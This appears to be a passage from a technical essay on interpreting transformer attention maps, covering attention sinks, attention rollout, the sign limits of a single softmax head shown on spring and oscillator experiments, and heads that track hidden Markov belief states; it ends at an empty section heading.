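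Barbero and colleagues add a reason why doing nothing should be so common. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors can become too alike to distinguish. In their account, sinks slow this down. When they changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the start token. This result is consistent with their account but doesn't show that the missing sink caused the difference, because a model trained with a start token may behave oddly without one for other reasons.

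### Sinks that carry something

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a position with a large attention weight but a small contribution. This makes "sinks contribute nothing" true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether every bright column in an attention map is a sink.

In image models, some attention sinks contribute to the positions that attend to them. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, examined vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2, one of these models, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position that attended to them. Fesser and colleagues call this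 a broadcast.

The two patterns look alike in an attention map but respond differently to intervention. Setting the sink's value vector to zero changed the final representations very little when the vector was already short, but changed them substantially in the broadcasting heads. Even in those heads, replacing the sink's value with one from a different image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value. Much of what these heads broadcast is therefore a constant largely unrelated to the image. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) likewise describes sinks as adding a shared bias to every position in models that combine text with other media.

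In most cases, the length of a position's value vector shows whether the position contributes anything. Fesser and colleagues prove that if a position holds at least 90 percent of the weight and the head's output is zero, its value vector can be at most a ninth as long as the longest one. If a sink this strong has a longer value vector, it must be adding something to the output.

### Models without sinks

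If heads use sinks as an off switch, giving them another one should make sinks unnecessary. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Despite this drop, perplexity improved, falling from 6.03 to 5.76 in a model with 15 billion parameters.

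In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, each head has a learned number that enters the softmax as if it were the score of one more token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model then discards this score's share of the attention without rescaling the rest, so the weights on real tokens can sum to much less than 1. GPT-OSS still has sinks on its first token, particularly in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this is because the extra slot has no value vector, so it lets a head do nothing, but can't supply a constant vector as a broadcasting sink does.

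Results from the gated vision models of Fesser and colleagues also support this. Gating reduced the number of do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate channel for shared information, and penalising attention for carrying it, reduced broadcasting sinks to 0.53.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces Elastic-Softmax, which adds a learned offset to each softmax weight and sets any negative result to zero. The offset starts at −1/n for a row with n visible tokens, so a uniform row initially becomes all zeros. Together with learned distance biases, this method left about 60 percent of the weights at zero. The model did about as well as a standard transformer on a set of reasoning tests (48.0 percent against 47.3).

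Qiu and colleagues apply their gate after the averaging, so the attention map doesn't show it, and a diffuse row may belong to a head whose gate is shut. In GPT-OSS, the weights on real tokens don't sum to 1, so an entropy computed from them alone isn't a proper entropy. The calculation must either include the discarded share as an extra entry or rescale the remaining weights.

### What to do with the sink when reading a row

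Let s be the weight on a sink. The head's output can be written as

s u(sink) + (1 − s) × (average of the other values)

where the average uses the other weights divided by 1 − s, so that they sum to 1 again. If the sink's value is near zero, only the second part remains. The average inside it depends on how the head chooses among the real tokens, and 1 − s works like a volume control.

The sink obscures both. Suppose three heads attend to a start token with a value of zero. Heads 1 and 2 give it 0.8 of their attention, about the average in Llama 3.1 405B, and head 3 gives it 0.98. Head 1 puts nine tenths of its remaining attention on one word and spreads the last tenth over ten others. Head 2 spreads its remaining attention evenly over 100 words. Head 3 divides its remaining attention exactly as head 1 does.

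| Head | Weight on sink | Largest other weight | Effective positions, all weights | Effective positions, sink removed | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 4.1 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.02 |

With the sink included, all three rows have low entropy and look peaked, although head 2 pools 100 words. A heatmap coloured from 0 to 1 can have the opposite effect, making a selective head look diffuse. Outside the sink, head 3 gives one word a weight of 0.018, which is 90 times the 0.0002 on each of its neighbours, but the two values look almost equally pale, so the row appears uniformly faint after its bright first column.

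Renormalising without the sink fixes both mistakes but hides how much each head writes. Heads 1 and 3 then have identical rows, although head 3 writes only a tenth as much, and a head with 0.9999 on its sink would look just as concentrated. When the remaining weight is that small, its pattern may also be little more than noise. Renormalising also hides whatever a sink with an ordinary value adds, such as a constant that acts like pseudo-counts in an estimate of frequencies. It is therefore best to report the sink's weight, the entropy of the remaining weights and the length of the head's output.

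Renormalising an attention map after the model has run doesn't affect the model, but renormalising the weights while it runs does. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from the cache, softmax redistributed their weight among the remaining tokens. The ratios between the remaining tokens' weights started out the same, but every head that had added almost nothing now made a full-sized contribution, and perplexity rose from about 5 to more than 5,000. Removing the start token from the input doesn't reveal the "real" attention pattern either. Barbero and colleagues found that this made the maps in Gemma 7B much smoother, which shows how the model behaves without its sink, not what pattern the sink had hidden.

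### A position is not a word

Weighted value norms measure how much a head takes from each position. Earlier heads may already have copied that information from other words, as with the word "a" that carried features of Zambia, so the norms don't show where it originated.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how quickly this becomes a problem. They used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each input would change a head's output, and expressed the results as shares that sum to 1. When the inputs were the vectors entering the head, the correlation between these shares and the attention weights was above 0.85 in 90 percent of heads. When the inputs were the original word embeddings, the correlation fell below 0.5 in most heads after four layers. In the last four of BERT's twelve layers, the median correlation was below 0.25.

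The mismatch was partly in direction. BERT's early heads attend mostly to preceding tokens and its later heads mostly to following ones. But by the later layers, the following tokens already contain a lot of information from preceding ones, so the later heads draw fairly evenly on both sides. Sharply peaked attention patterns also became less sharp when traced back to the input words. A head that put all its weight on the separator or a neighbouring token was often collecting information from much of the input.

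Pascual and colleagues concluded that the separator stores general context, which can be true even if it adds very little. Their gradient-based shares sum to 1 for every head, including heads that write almost nothing. The gradients show where such a head's output came from, and the weighted norms show that the output was small.

### Attention rollout and its successors

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to trace attention weights back to the input words. For each layer, they average the attention maps of all heads into one table A. They then replace A with ½A + ½I, where I is the table that gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. The ½I term represents what the residual stream carries forward. They then multiply the tables of all layers together.

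Suppose a model has three tokens and two layers. In layer 1, position 2 attends equally to positions 1 and 2, and position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 attends only to position 2. Rollout treats each position's output as half its own input and half what it attends to. After layer 1, position 2 is therefore one quarter word 1 and three quarters word 2. After layer 2, position 3 is half itself and half position 2, which gives shares of 0.125 for word 1, 0.375 for word 2 and 0.5 for word 3. Word 1 has a share even though it appears to play no part in the layer-2 map.

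In Abnar and Zuidema's tests, rollout agreed better than raw attention with importance scores from blanking out words and from gradients. But rollout still treats attention weight as contribution, so it can greatly overstate the contribution of sinks. Suppose every layer puts 0.8 of its attention on the start token. Rollout halves this to account for the residual connection, so each layer moves 0.4 of the remaining credit to the start token. That credit stays there because the start token can attend only to itself. After 12 layers the start token has 99.8 percent of the credit, even if its value vectors are all zero.

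Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual stream always matter equally, and, as Pascual and colleagues note, it omits the feed-forward layers. It can't represent cancellation either, because it multiplies only non-negative numbers. A theorem by Barbero and colleagues gives a similar calculation a firmer basis. They multiply the weights along each path from an early token to a final position, add up the results and multiply by a constant. This gives an upper limit on how much the final vector can respond to a small change in the early token if the attention weights stay fixed. A small limit can rule out a strong influence of this kind, but the calculation can't show that one exists.

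Later methods keep the multiplication across layers but replace the attention weights with better measures of contribution. GlobEnc, by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), uses the lengths of the value vectors and includes the residual connection and layer normalization, so a sink with a value near zero gets a low score. ALTI, by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), scores each position by how close its vector is to the layer's whole output, so the score depends on direction as well as length.

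GlobEnc and ALTI both did well in their authors' tests, but the results are hard to reconcile. The main evidence for GlobEnc is that it agrees with gradient-based scores better than earlier methods do, while the main evidence for ALTI is that it gives more faithful explanations than gradient-based methods. If gradient-based scores are unreliable, agreeing with them is weak evidence for GlobEnc. Deleting or replacing a word and measuring how the prediction changes is a more direct test, although it captures the word's effect through every route in the model and can't isolate one head's attention.

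## What can a weighted average of past inputs compute?

An average of several numbers always lies between the smallest and the largest. An attention head has a similar limit. Its weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so its weighted average of the value vectors stays within their convex hull, the region they enclose. *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* (2025) states this limit as a lemma, and *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) conjectured that it makes a network's functions harder to adjust during training. How much the limit restricts a model depends on what the rest of the network can do with the average.

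Simple physical systems are useful for testing what a weighted average can compute, because physicists can often write down the best predictor exactly. Besides the Van der Pol oscillator, Duthé and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on springs, a reaction-diffusion equation and a fluid flow, each to predict the next reading from a few recent ones.

### A head as an autoregression

An autoregression predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of recent values, with a fixed coefficient for each lag. Duthé and colleagues show that a head does nearly the same thing if a linear readout replaces the MLP. Write e(j) for the embedded reading at lag j (so e(0) is the latest), w(j) for its attention weight and R for the readout matrix. The residual stream carries e(0), the head adds its average, and the readout multiplies the sum:

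prediction = R e(0) + w(0) M e(0) + w(1) M e(1) + … + w(n−1) M e(n−1), where M = R W_V

In their single-spring experiments, they switched off the residual term, R e(0), to see what attention can do alone. The coefficient for lag j is then w(j) M, where w(j) is a share between 0 and 1 and M is the same matrix for every lag. An ordinary autoregression can have a different matrix for each lag. If the series consists of single numbers, M is also a single number, so all the coefficients have the same sign.

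Unlike an autoregression, a head has weights that depend on the input, so its coefficients can change at every step. This is a disadvantage when the right coefficients are constant. *Beyond Similarity* (Twitty, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proves that one softmax head can't apply a fixed filter with both positive and negative coefficients to every input. The proof shrinks all the inputs by a factor c. The values and the target output also shrink by c, so c cancels. The attention scores shrink by c², because each is a product of two inputs, and as they approach zero the weights become uniform.

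Taken literally, the argument excludes every fixed set of unequal coefficients, whatever their signs. A learned position vector avoids the problem because it stays the same size when the signal shrinks. Duthé and colleagues included one in their spring model, which needed it because the motion of a damped spring dies away.

### One spring at two stiffnesses

The spring holds a mass of 1 kg with light damping. Duthé and colleagues released it 10 mm from rest, recorded its displacement 25 times a second, and had the head predict each reading from the two before it. For mass m, damping c, angular frequency ω and time step Δ, the exact coefficients are:

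latest reading: 2 exp(−cΔ/2m) cos(ωΔ)

previous reading: −exp(−cΔ/m)

| Stiffness | Frequency | Readings per cycle | Latest | Previous | One head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 N/m | 7.12 Hz | 3.5 | −0.43 | −0.98 | Succeeds |
| 500 N/m | 3.56 Hz | 7.0 | 1.24 | −0.98 | Fails |

For the stiffer spring, Duthé and colleagues give the coefficients as −0.4352 and −0.9802. The formula gives −0.428 for the first, a negligible difference here. The coefficients sum to −1.4154, so a head can match them with a weight of 0.31 on the latest reading, 0.69 on the previous one, and an output scale of −1.4154. The trained head reproduced the oscillation and its decay, with a clear spectral peak near 7.12 Hz.

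The softer spring needs one positive and one negative coefficient, and a single output scale cannot give two positive weights opposite signs. The trained head's predictions still oscillated, but their spectrum had no distinct peak at the spring's natural frequency.

If we ignore damping and hold the weights fixed, a head that can't give its weights the signs it needs does best by disregarding the previous reading and predicting 0.63 times the latest. This leaves about 61 percent of the variance unexplained. The ideal attention row is then sharply peaked on the latest reading, even though the next reading depends on both of the last two. Anyone who inferred from such a map that only the latest reading matters would be wrong about the system and would miss why the model fails.

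The stiffer spring was easy because its recordings contain fewer than four readings per cycle, which makes the cosine in the table negative. At 50 readings a second, the same spring would also need weights of mixed sign. The failure is closer to the normal case than the success is, because smooth signals generally need mixed signs when the sampling is fine. The natural forecast for such a signal adds its last change to its latest value, which gives 2x(t) − x(t−1).

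### How a network gets its minus signs

Duthé and colleagues solved the softer spring by adding a second head. Each head still computes an average, but the output layer can subtract one average from the other. For example, one head could put weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the latest and previous readings, and the other could put 0.2 and 0.8. Output scales of 1.98 and −1.72 would then give exactly the required coefficients, 1.24 and −0.98. Neither attention map would show the subtraction.

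In the trained model, the two output scales were 1.087 and −1.244. Their opposite signs matter more than the exact numbers, which don't quite fit the published formula. Under the formula, the scales should add up to 0.26, the same total as the two coefficients, but they add up to −0.157. The heads may also have rescaled their values, which the formula leaves out.

One head is enough if the residual stream is switched back on. The head can average the two readings evenly, because 2.22 times the latest reading minus 1.96 times the mean gives the same two coefficients. The obstacle therefore affects a single head that lacks the residual connection found in every standard transformer. With more than two lags, though, the residual stream removes the constraint only from the latest reading's coefficient, and the older coefficients must still share a sign. The same constraint affects heads that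 track a hidden Markov state.

A network that can represent a subtraction may still not learn it. Twitty and colleagues trained small models with two layers and two heads to recover overlapping waves from noisy data. Ordinary softmax attention had a mean squared error of 0.0972, against 0.0028 for their design, which allows negative weights. The advantage mostly disappeared on standard forecasting datasets. Adding the design to PatchTST left the average error at 0.230 on weather data and 0.345 on electricity-transformer data. It helped more in classification, where average accuracy over 28 datasets rose from 65.6 to 69.2 percent.

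### Two masses and one missing displacement

Two masses joined by springs vibrate at two frequencies at once. Duthé and colleagues report frequencies of 4.1 and 9.5 Hz, although the stiffnesses they list imply 3.3 Hz for the lower frequency. They varied how much of the system the model's input covered.

Given the displacements of both masses at three successive times, the model recovered both frequencies, and its attention map stayed fairly constant over time. Given only one mass's displacement at three times, it recovered neither frequency, and its attention switched rapidly between lags. When given that mass's displacement at a fourth time as well, the model recovered both frequencies, and its attention became more structured and covered a wider set of lags.

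The difference comes from the number of lags an autoregression needs. Each frequency requires two coefficients, so predicting one displacement from its own past, which contains two frequencies, takes four lags. No fixed linear predictor can do it with three, whatever the signs of its coefficients. The sign constraint may not have limited the four-lag model. If the sampling rate was again 25 Hz, the exact coefficients for 4.1 and 9.5 Hz (ignoring damping) are about −0.43, −0.50, −0.43 and −1.00, and a single head can represent them because they are all negative. At a finer sampling interval, the coefficients would again have mixed signs.

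Duthé and colleagues could see the switching because they plotted attention over time. A map averaged over the whole recording would have hidden it.

### Recovering hidden variables from the past

The fourth reading made up for a displacement missing from the model's input. This is an example of delay embedding, which reconstructs a system's full state from past readings of one variable.

Plotted as position against velocity, the Van der Pol oscillator's motion settles into a closed loop called a limit cycle. Plotting only the position flattens the loop onto a line, where nearly every point stands for two states, one with the position rising and one with it falling. Plotting the position against its value a moment earlier opens the loop up again.

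A delay embedding treats n successive readings of one variable as the coordinates of a point. Takens proved in 1981 that for a smooth, deterministic system whose long-run motion has dimension d, and for almost any choice of measured variable, n ≥ 2d + 1 readings are enough to give every state its own point. This works because two d-dimensional surfaces in n-dimensional space typically intersect in 2d − n dimensions, so they typically don't meet when n is greater than 2d. Curves, for example, often cross on a page but usually miss each other in a room.

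Duthé and colleagues set d to 2, for position and velocity, and so gave their models five readings. The limit cycle by itself has dimension 1 and would need only three. The number given by the theorem is always enough, but fewer readings often work. For example, two successive positions of an oscillator measured at short intervals give a good estimate of its velocity.

Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, point out that the theorem doesn't cover noisy measurements or determine which delays work best. In their demonstration, too few delays amplified the noise, and too many folded the motion into more dimensions than a predictor can easily handle.

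A delay embedding keeps its n readings as separate coordinates, while an attention head takes their weighted average. If each reading is a single number and there is no positional encoding, the head's output is that average times a fixed vector, however wide the model is. Takens' theorem shows that five separate readings determine the state, but it doesn't guarantee that their average does.

### The Van der Pol experiment

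Duthé and colleagues simulated the oscillator from 1,500 random starting points, with a time step of 0.1, and tested the trained models on a long run around the limit cycle. The transformers received five successive readings, while an MLP of the same size, used for comparison, received only the latest one. They also fitted a polynomial autoregression to five readings. Each neural network's error is an average over ten training runs. "Width" is the number of components in the vector that the MLP receives.

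| Model | Error, position and velocity given | Error, only position given |
|---|---|---|
| MLP alone | 0.00000015 | 0.0249 |
| Transformer, no positional encoding, width 1 | – | 0.00179 |
| Transformer, no positional encoding, width 2 | 0.00000028 | 0.00177 |
| Transformer, learned encoding, width 1 | – | 0.00058 |
| Transformer, learned encoding, width 2 | 0.00000010 | 0.00002 |
| Polynomial autoregression | 0.00071 | 0.00219 |

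History made little difference when the models could observe the full state, but a large difference when they could observe only position. The MLP's error of 0.0249 is about what we should expect from a model that doesn't know the velocity. The position changes at a typical speed of about 1.5, so it moves about 0.15 up or down in one time step, and a model that can't tell which makes a squared error of about 0.02. The transformers reduced the error by a factor of 14 to 1,200.

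Plots of the transformer's internal vectors also support the idea that it recovers the missing information. For one position, the head's output took two distinct values, depending on the direction of motion. In the width-2 models, the MLP's input vectors traced a closed loop.

The diffuse attention in the position-only models has nearly uniform weights without positional encoding and weights that vary by lag with a learned encoding. Duthé and colleagues compare the first pattern to a sample mean and the second to a filter with a finite memory, but they leave open whether the second pattern matches any standard filter.

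A head that can't consistently prefer any particular lag can easily end up averaging all the readings, which explains the uniform pattern. The last position can attend to all five readings, so the causal mask gives it no information about their order, and shuffling the four older readings would leave the head's output unchanged. The scores can depend only on the readings' values. A head that favours high values, for example, would favour recent readings when the readings are rising and old ones when they are falling. Neighbouring readings are also similar, so their scores tend to be similar.

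### Why an even average can be enough

An average has no information about order, but subtracting it from the latest position can reveal the direction of motion. Suppose the latest position is 1.0 and the velocity is +1. The five readings, latest first, are then about 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.8. If the velocity is −1, they are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.2. The latest position minus the mean is 0.2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second.

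In general, the reading at lag j is approximately x − 0.1jv, where x is the latest position and v is the velocity. The lags 0 to 4 average 2, so

x − mean ≈ 0.2v

The transformer can do this subtraction because the residual stream carries the latest reading separately. Even a model of width 1 can use the result, because the head only has to add a negative multiple of its average to the latest reading. The next position is about x + 0.1v, which equals 1.5x − 0.5 × mean. On the limit cycle, this formula has a mean squared error of about 0.001. The trained models without positional encoding had an error of 0.0018, which is consistent with this kind of calculation.

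The head pools its recent history into an average, which the network can use as a reference point for measuring how fast the position is changing now. The network doesn't need the average as a summary of the past.

Weightings other than an even average can also give the velocity. The table compares three rows of attention weights. Its last column gives the variance of each row's velocity estimate if every reading has independent noise with variance 1.

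| Attention weights | Latest reading minus average | Noise variance of velocity estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All on lag 1 | 0.1v | 200 |
| Even over lags 0 to 4 | 0.2v | 20 |
| All on lag 4 | 0.4v | 12.5 |

Two of the rows are completely peaked, and one of these handles noise better than the diffuse row, though it is somewhat less accurate when the velocity is changing. This weakens Duthé and colleagues' argument that diffuse attention is expected because the model needs several positions. The residual stream already supplies one of them, and a second is enough for a good estimate. The theory predicts that the head should put weight on at least one older reading, but not that it should spread its weight over many.

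### What positional encoding added

For the Van der Pol oscillator, learned positional encoding reduced the error to about a third in models of width 1 and by a factor of 86 in models of width 2. Yet Duthé and colleagues write of this experiment that encoding can reshape attention without systematically improving accuracy. Their table contradicts this for the oscillator when only position is visible, and they call the improvement measurable in their closing discussion.

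Their explanation is that the five readings may already contain enough information, and encoding only changes how the model organises it. The readings do contain enough information. A model of width 2 without encoding can pass the latest reading and the mean to its MLP as two separate numbers, which determine the velocity in this noise-free system. Yet the models didn't learn to use this information, since widening them from 1 to 2 only lowered their error from 0.00179 to 0.00177.

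The improvement with positional encoding doesn't show that lag-specific weights are better either, because the encoding changed more than the weights. Duthé and colleagues added the position vectors to the tokens before computing the values, so the head's output includes a weighted average of position vectors, which changes with the weights. This could give the MLP extra information. Ostrow and colleagues avoided the ambiguity in their transformers by using positional encoding only in the attention scores.

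The result was different for the Chafee-Infante equation, which describes a quantity that spreads along a line by diffusion while a reaction pushes it towards 1 or −1. With the settings Duthé and colleagues chose, its long-run motion has two dimensions. Their models received five successive readings from a single point near one end of the line. Attention again covered several lags, but this time the attention maps looked similar with and without positional encoding, and the encoding didn't systematically improve accuracy.

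The width of the model mattered more. Models of width 2 gave erratic results, some worse than an MLP with no history, and their internal vectors collapsed into a thick curve instead of forming a surface. At width 3, the errors were lowest and the surface unfolded in all but one of the models. Models of both widths had the five readings that Takens' theorem requires, so the problem at width 2 was in compressing them.

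In a final experiment on fluid flowing past a cylinder, Duthé and colleagues showed that good predictions don't prove that a model has reconstructed the state. They trained one model on a short history of the velocity at one point, and another on the same history plus the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Both predicted the next reading reasonably well. But the first model represented flows with different Reynolds numbers by overlapping vectors. Reconstructing the whole flow from its vectors gave an error about 67 times as large as reconstructing it from the second model's vectors.

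### Does diffuse attention show that a model is reconstructing a state?

The accuracy results show that history helps when part of the state is hidden, but they don't show whether diffuse attention is a sign that history is helping. The obvious check is whether attention is also diffuse in the Van der Pol models that received both position and velocity, since they had no hidden state to reconstruct. Duthé and colleagues report these models' errors but show no attention maps for them.

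These models may well have had diffuse attention too. Their weights had to sum to 1, their five inputs were similar, and they had no start token to use as a sink. Training could also have kept the head's output small by shrinking its values, which would leave little pressure to concentrate the weights anywhere. Diffuse attention isn't evidence of reconstruction if these models' maps are as diffuse as the others, but if they attend mainly to the latest reading, the interpretation of Duthé and colleagues becomes much stronger.

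The comparison with the MLP doesn't show how much of the transformers' improvement comes from attention and how much from having a history, because the MLP received one reading and the transformers received five. An MLP with all five readings as separate inputs would show this. The polynomial autoregression comes closest to this control. It had the same five readings, and its error of 0.00219 was not far from that of the transformers without positional encoding.

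Other research better supports the claim that transformers can reconstruct hidden variables, but gives less support to the claim about attention maps. Ostrow and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on noisy readings of one of the three variables in the Lorenz system, which is chaotic. They could decode the two hidden variables from the attention layer's output, and the decoding improved during training. Across their transformers and a second type of sequence model, decoding quality and prediction quality had a correlation of 0.76. They left the question of which delays a transformer selects to future work.

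In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) tested whether a model uses more of the past when the system it is predicting is more complicated. They trained two-layer transformers on one system and tested them on another whose number of variables they could adjust, showing the model only one variable. To measure how much history a model effectively used, they found the Markov chain that best matched its predictions and counted the past values that chain depends on. The count grew in proportion to the dimension of the system's motion, as Takens' theorem suggests.

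Bao and colleagues also found that the stable rank of the attention rollout grew with the dimension. Stable rank measures roughly how many independent patterns the rows contain, so this growth doesn't show that attention became more diffuse. A map whose rows are all the same even average has a stable rank of 1, the lowest possible. The stable rank is highest when each position attends only to itself.

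Past inputs can also be useful when the current input gives the full state. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, gave small transformers both the position and the velocity of a frictionless oscillator, but varied its frequency and the time step from one series to the next. The models predicted better with more context, presumably because earlier readings helped them estimate these constants. Diffuse attention in such a model could therefore reflect estimating constants rather than reconstructing a hidden state. This doesn't apply to the Van der Pol models, whose oscillator always had the same constants.

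Duthé and colleagues cite that work for showing that attention acts as an autoregression with convex weights. Its main conclusion, however, is that the models probably multiply the current position and velocity by a matrix exponential, a matrix that moves them forward one time step. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this with two other numerical methods. The matrix exponential explained up to 78 percent of the variance in a model's hidden states, against 53 and 42 percent for the alternatives. When they replaced hidden states with ones calculated from the matrix exponential, 18 of 25 models still predicted better than a baseline guess. With damping, the evidence was much weaker, and the highest explained variance fell to 16 percent.

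Duthé and colleagues did not intervene on their attention weights in this way. In a trained Van der Pol model with positional encoding, one could replace the last row of attention with equal weights, or move all the weight to lag 4, while leaving everything else unchanged. If the error stayed about the same, the particular weights would matter little to the prediction. A rise in error would mean that the trained model depends on them, though the task might not require them.

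Removing attention from a trained model can hurt its accuracy much more than training it without attention from the start. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports that setting the attention output of trained PatchTST models to zero raised forecasting error by up to 34.8 percent. Models trained without attention avoided 75 to 95 percent of the increase in error on six of the eight datasets.

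## Can diffuse attention track a hidden state?

Five exact readings of an oscillator's position are enough to determine its velocity. In other processes, the hidden state changes at random and each token gives only noisy evidence of it, so a predictor can at best work out how probable each state is. For one family of such processes, theory gives the attention weight at each lag, so we can compare a diffuse attention row with those weights.

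### Belief states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process with a set of hidden states. At each step, it moves to a state with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens. The belief state lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and it contains all the information those tokens provide about future tokens.

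The example here, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, 0, 1 and 2. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. Each state has a most likely token, which it emits with probability α, and the other two tokens are equally likely. In the long run, the process spends a third of its time in each state.

To update a belief exactly, an observer first applies the transition probabilities to it. The observer then multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would emit the token just seen, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

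Take x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. Before any tokens, each state has probability 1/3. After a 0, the probabilities are 0.6 for the state that favours 0 and 0.2 for each of the others. The state may change before the next token, which moves the probabilities to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. If the next token is also 0, multiplying these by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.735, 0.133 and 0.133.

This procedure is recursive, since each update starts from the previous belief, but an attention head processes positions in parallel. In a one-layer transformer, the value at position 40 depends only on that position and its token, so it can't depend on the belief after token 39. More layers allow more sequential steps, but only a limited number. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that arbitrary state dynamics require a recurrent model, one that feeds its state at each step into the next.

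### One correction per token

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a head could do instead. It could start from the belief with no evidence, π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and add a separate correction for each token:

constrained belief = π + sum over n of [P(current state | token n steps back) − π]

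Each term is the change that one token would make if the observer had seen nothing else. In the example, a 0 at the current position adds (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). An older 0 adds less, because the state has had time to change.

The transition matrix T determines how much less. Its entries are 1 − 2x on the diagonal and x elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − 3x (twice). The even distribution has eigenvalue 1, so it stays the same from step to step. Any departure from it shrinks, being multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. In the example, the favoured state's excess over 1/3 was multiplied by 0.55 when the belief moved forward, falling from 0.267 to 0.147.

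The correction for a token n steps back is therefore (1 − 3x)^n times the correction for the same token now. The first factor depends only on the lag and the second only on the token, so a head's attention weights can supply the decay and its values can supply the token's correction. If so, attention to the token n steps back should fall as (1 − 3x)^n, almost regardless of which tokens occurred.

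With x = 0.15, the relative weights for lags 0 to 3 are 1, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17, and the effective number of positions over ten tokens is 4.5. With x = 0.05, each weight is 0.85 times the one before, and the effective number is 9.0, so the row would look almost uniform. With x = 1/3, the next state is equally likely to be any of the three, and only the current token matters.

The constrained belief is only an approximation. The table shows how probable the state that favours 0 is after a run of 0s, with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

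| Length of run | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.872 |
| Very long | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The constrained belief overshoots because each token adds a fixed amount, however confident the observer already is. The approximation is best when α is close to 1/3, because each token is then weak evidence and multiplying small adjustments is nearly the same as adding them. When the evidence is strong, the approximation can produce negative probabilities. At x = 0.15, this would happen to the other two states after a long run of 0s if α is above about 0.63.

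### What the trained heads did

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each combination of x and α and recorded its activations on every possible sequence of up to ten tokens. The models used learned position vectors and no start token. In one-head models with x below 1/3, the attention weights barely depended on the tokens and fell exponentially with the lag, at close to the predicted rate.

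The prediction applies only to tokens before the current one. The residual stream also carries the current token, so the head can supply any part of that token's correction. The theory therefore doesn't determine the head's weight on the current token. The weight on any earlier token must be multiplied by 1 − 3x each time the current position advances by one.

At position 2, the first token is the only earlier token, so it receives all the attention weight that position 2 doesn't place on itself. Piotrowski and colleagues found that this weight was much larger than the weight later tokens received from their immediate successors, and that the first token's value vector was correspondingly shorter.

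If x = 0.15 and every position keeps the same share of attention for itself, then at position 3 the first token gets 55 percent of the remaining weight and the second gets 45 percent. But the first token's value is only 0.45 times as long as the second's, so its contribution is 0.55 times the second's, as the theory requires. The decay law holds exactly for weight times value, but it holds for the weights alone only when the values have equal lengths.

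The values matched the theory too. They formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The token embeddings lay along the same directions, as predicted, except at the first two positions, where they pointed opposite to the prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues have no explanation for this.

After attention, the activations for all the sequences formed a fractal pattern that closely matched the constrained beliefs for α between 0.2 and 0.6. The match worsened gradually outside this range. After the MLP, the pattern matched the exact beliefs instead. The MLP processes one position at a time, so it must correct the head's output by stretching and compressing the space, for example by moving 0.926 to 0.818. It is still unclear how the MLP does this in general.

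The MLP can only correct differences that remain after the averaging. The sequences 0, 1 and 1, 0 lead to different exact beliefs because the more recent token is better evidence. With decaying weights, the constrained belief in the state that favours 0 is 0.347 for the first sequence and 0.527 for the second. With an even average of the same values, the two sequences would differ only in what the residual stream carries.

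### When the decay factor is negative

If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the process never stays in the same state, so a 0 one step back is evidence against the state that favours 0, while a 0 two steps back is weak evidence for it. Starting from the current token and going back, the relative weights are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125.

A single head can't produce these alternating signs, for the same reason that one head failed on the softer spring. The one-head models learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted worse. In the two-head model, the heads learned values that point in opposite directions for the same token. One head supplied the positive corrections at even lags, and the other the negative corrections at odd lags. Each head's attention weight should be multiplied by (1 − 3x)² for every two steps further back, which is 0.25 at x = 0.5.

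### How much the match proves

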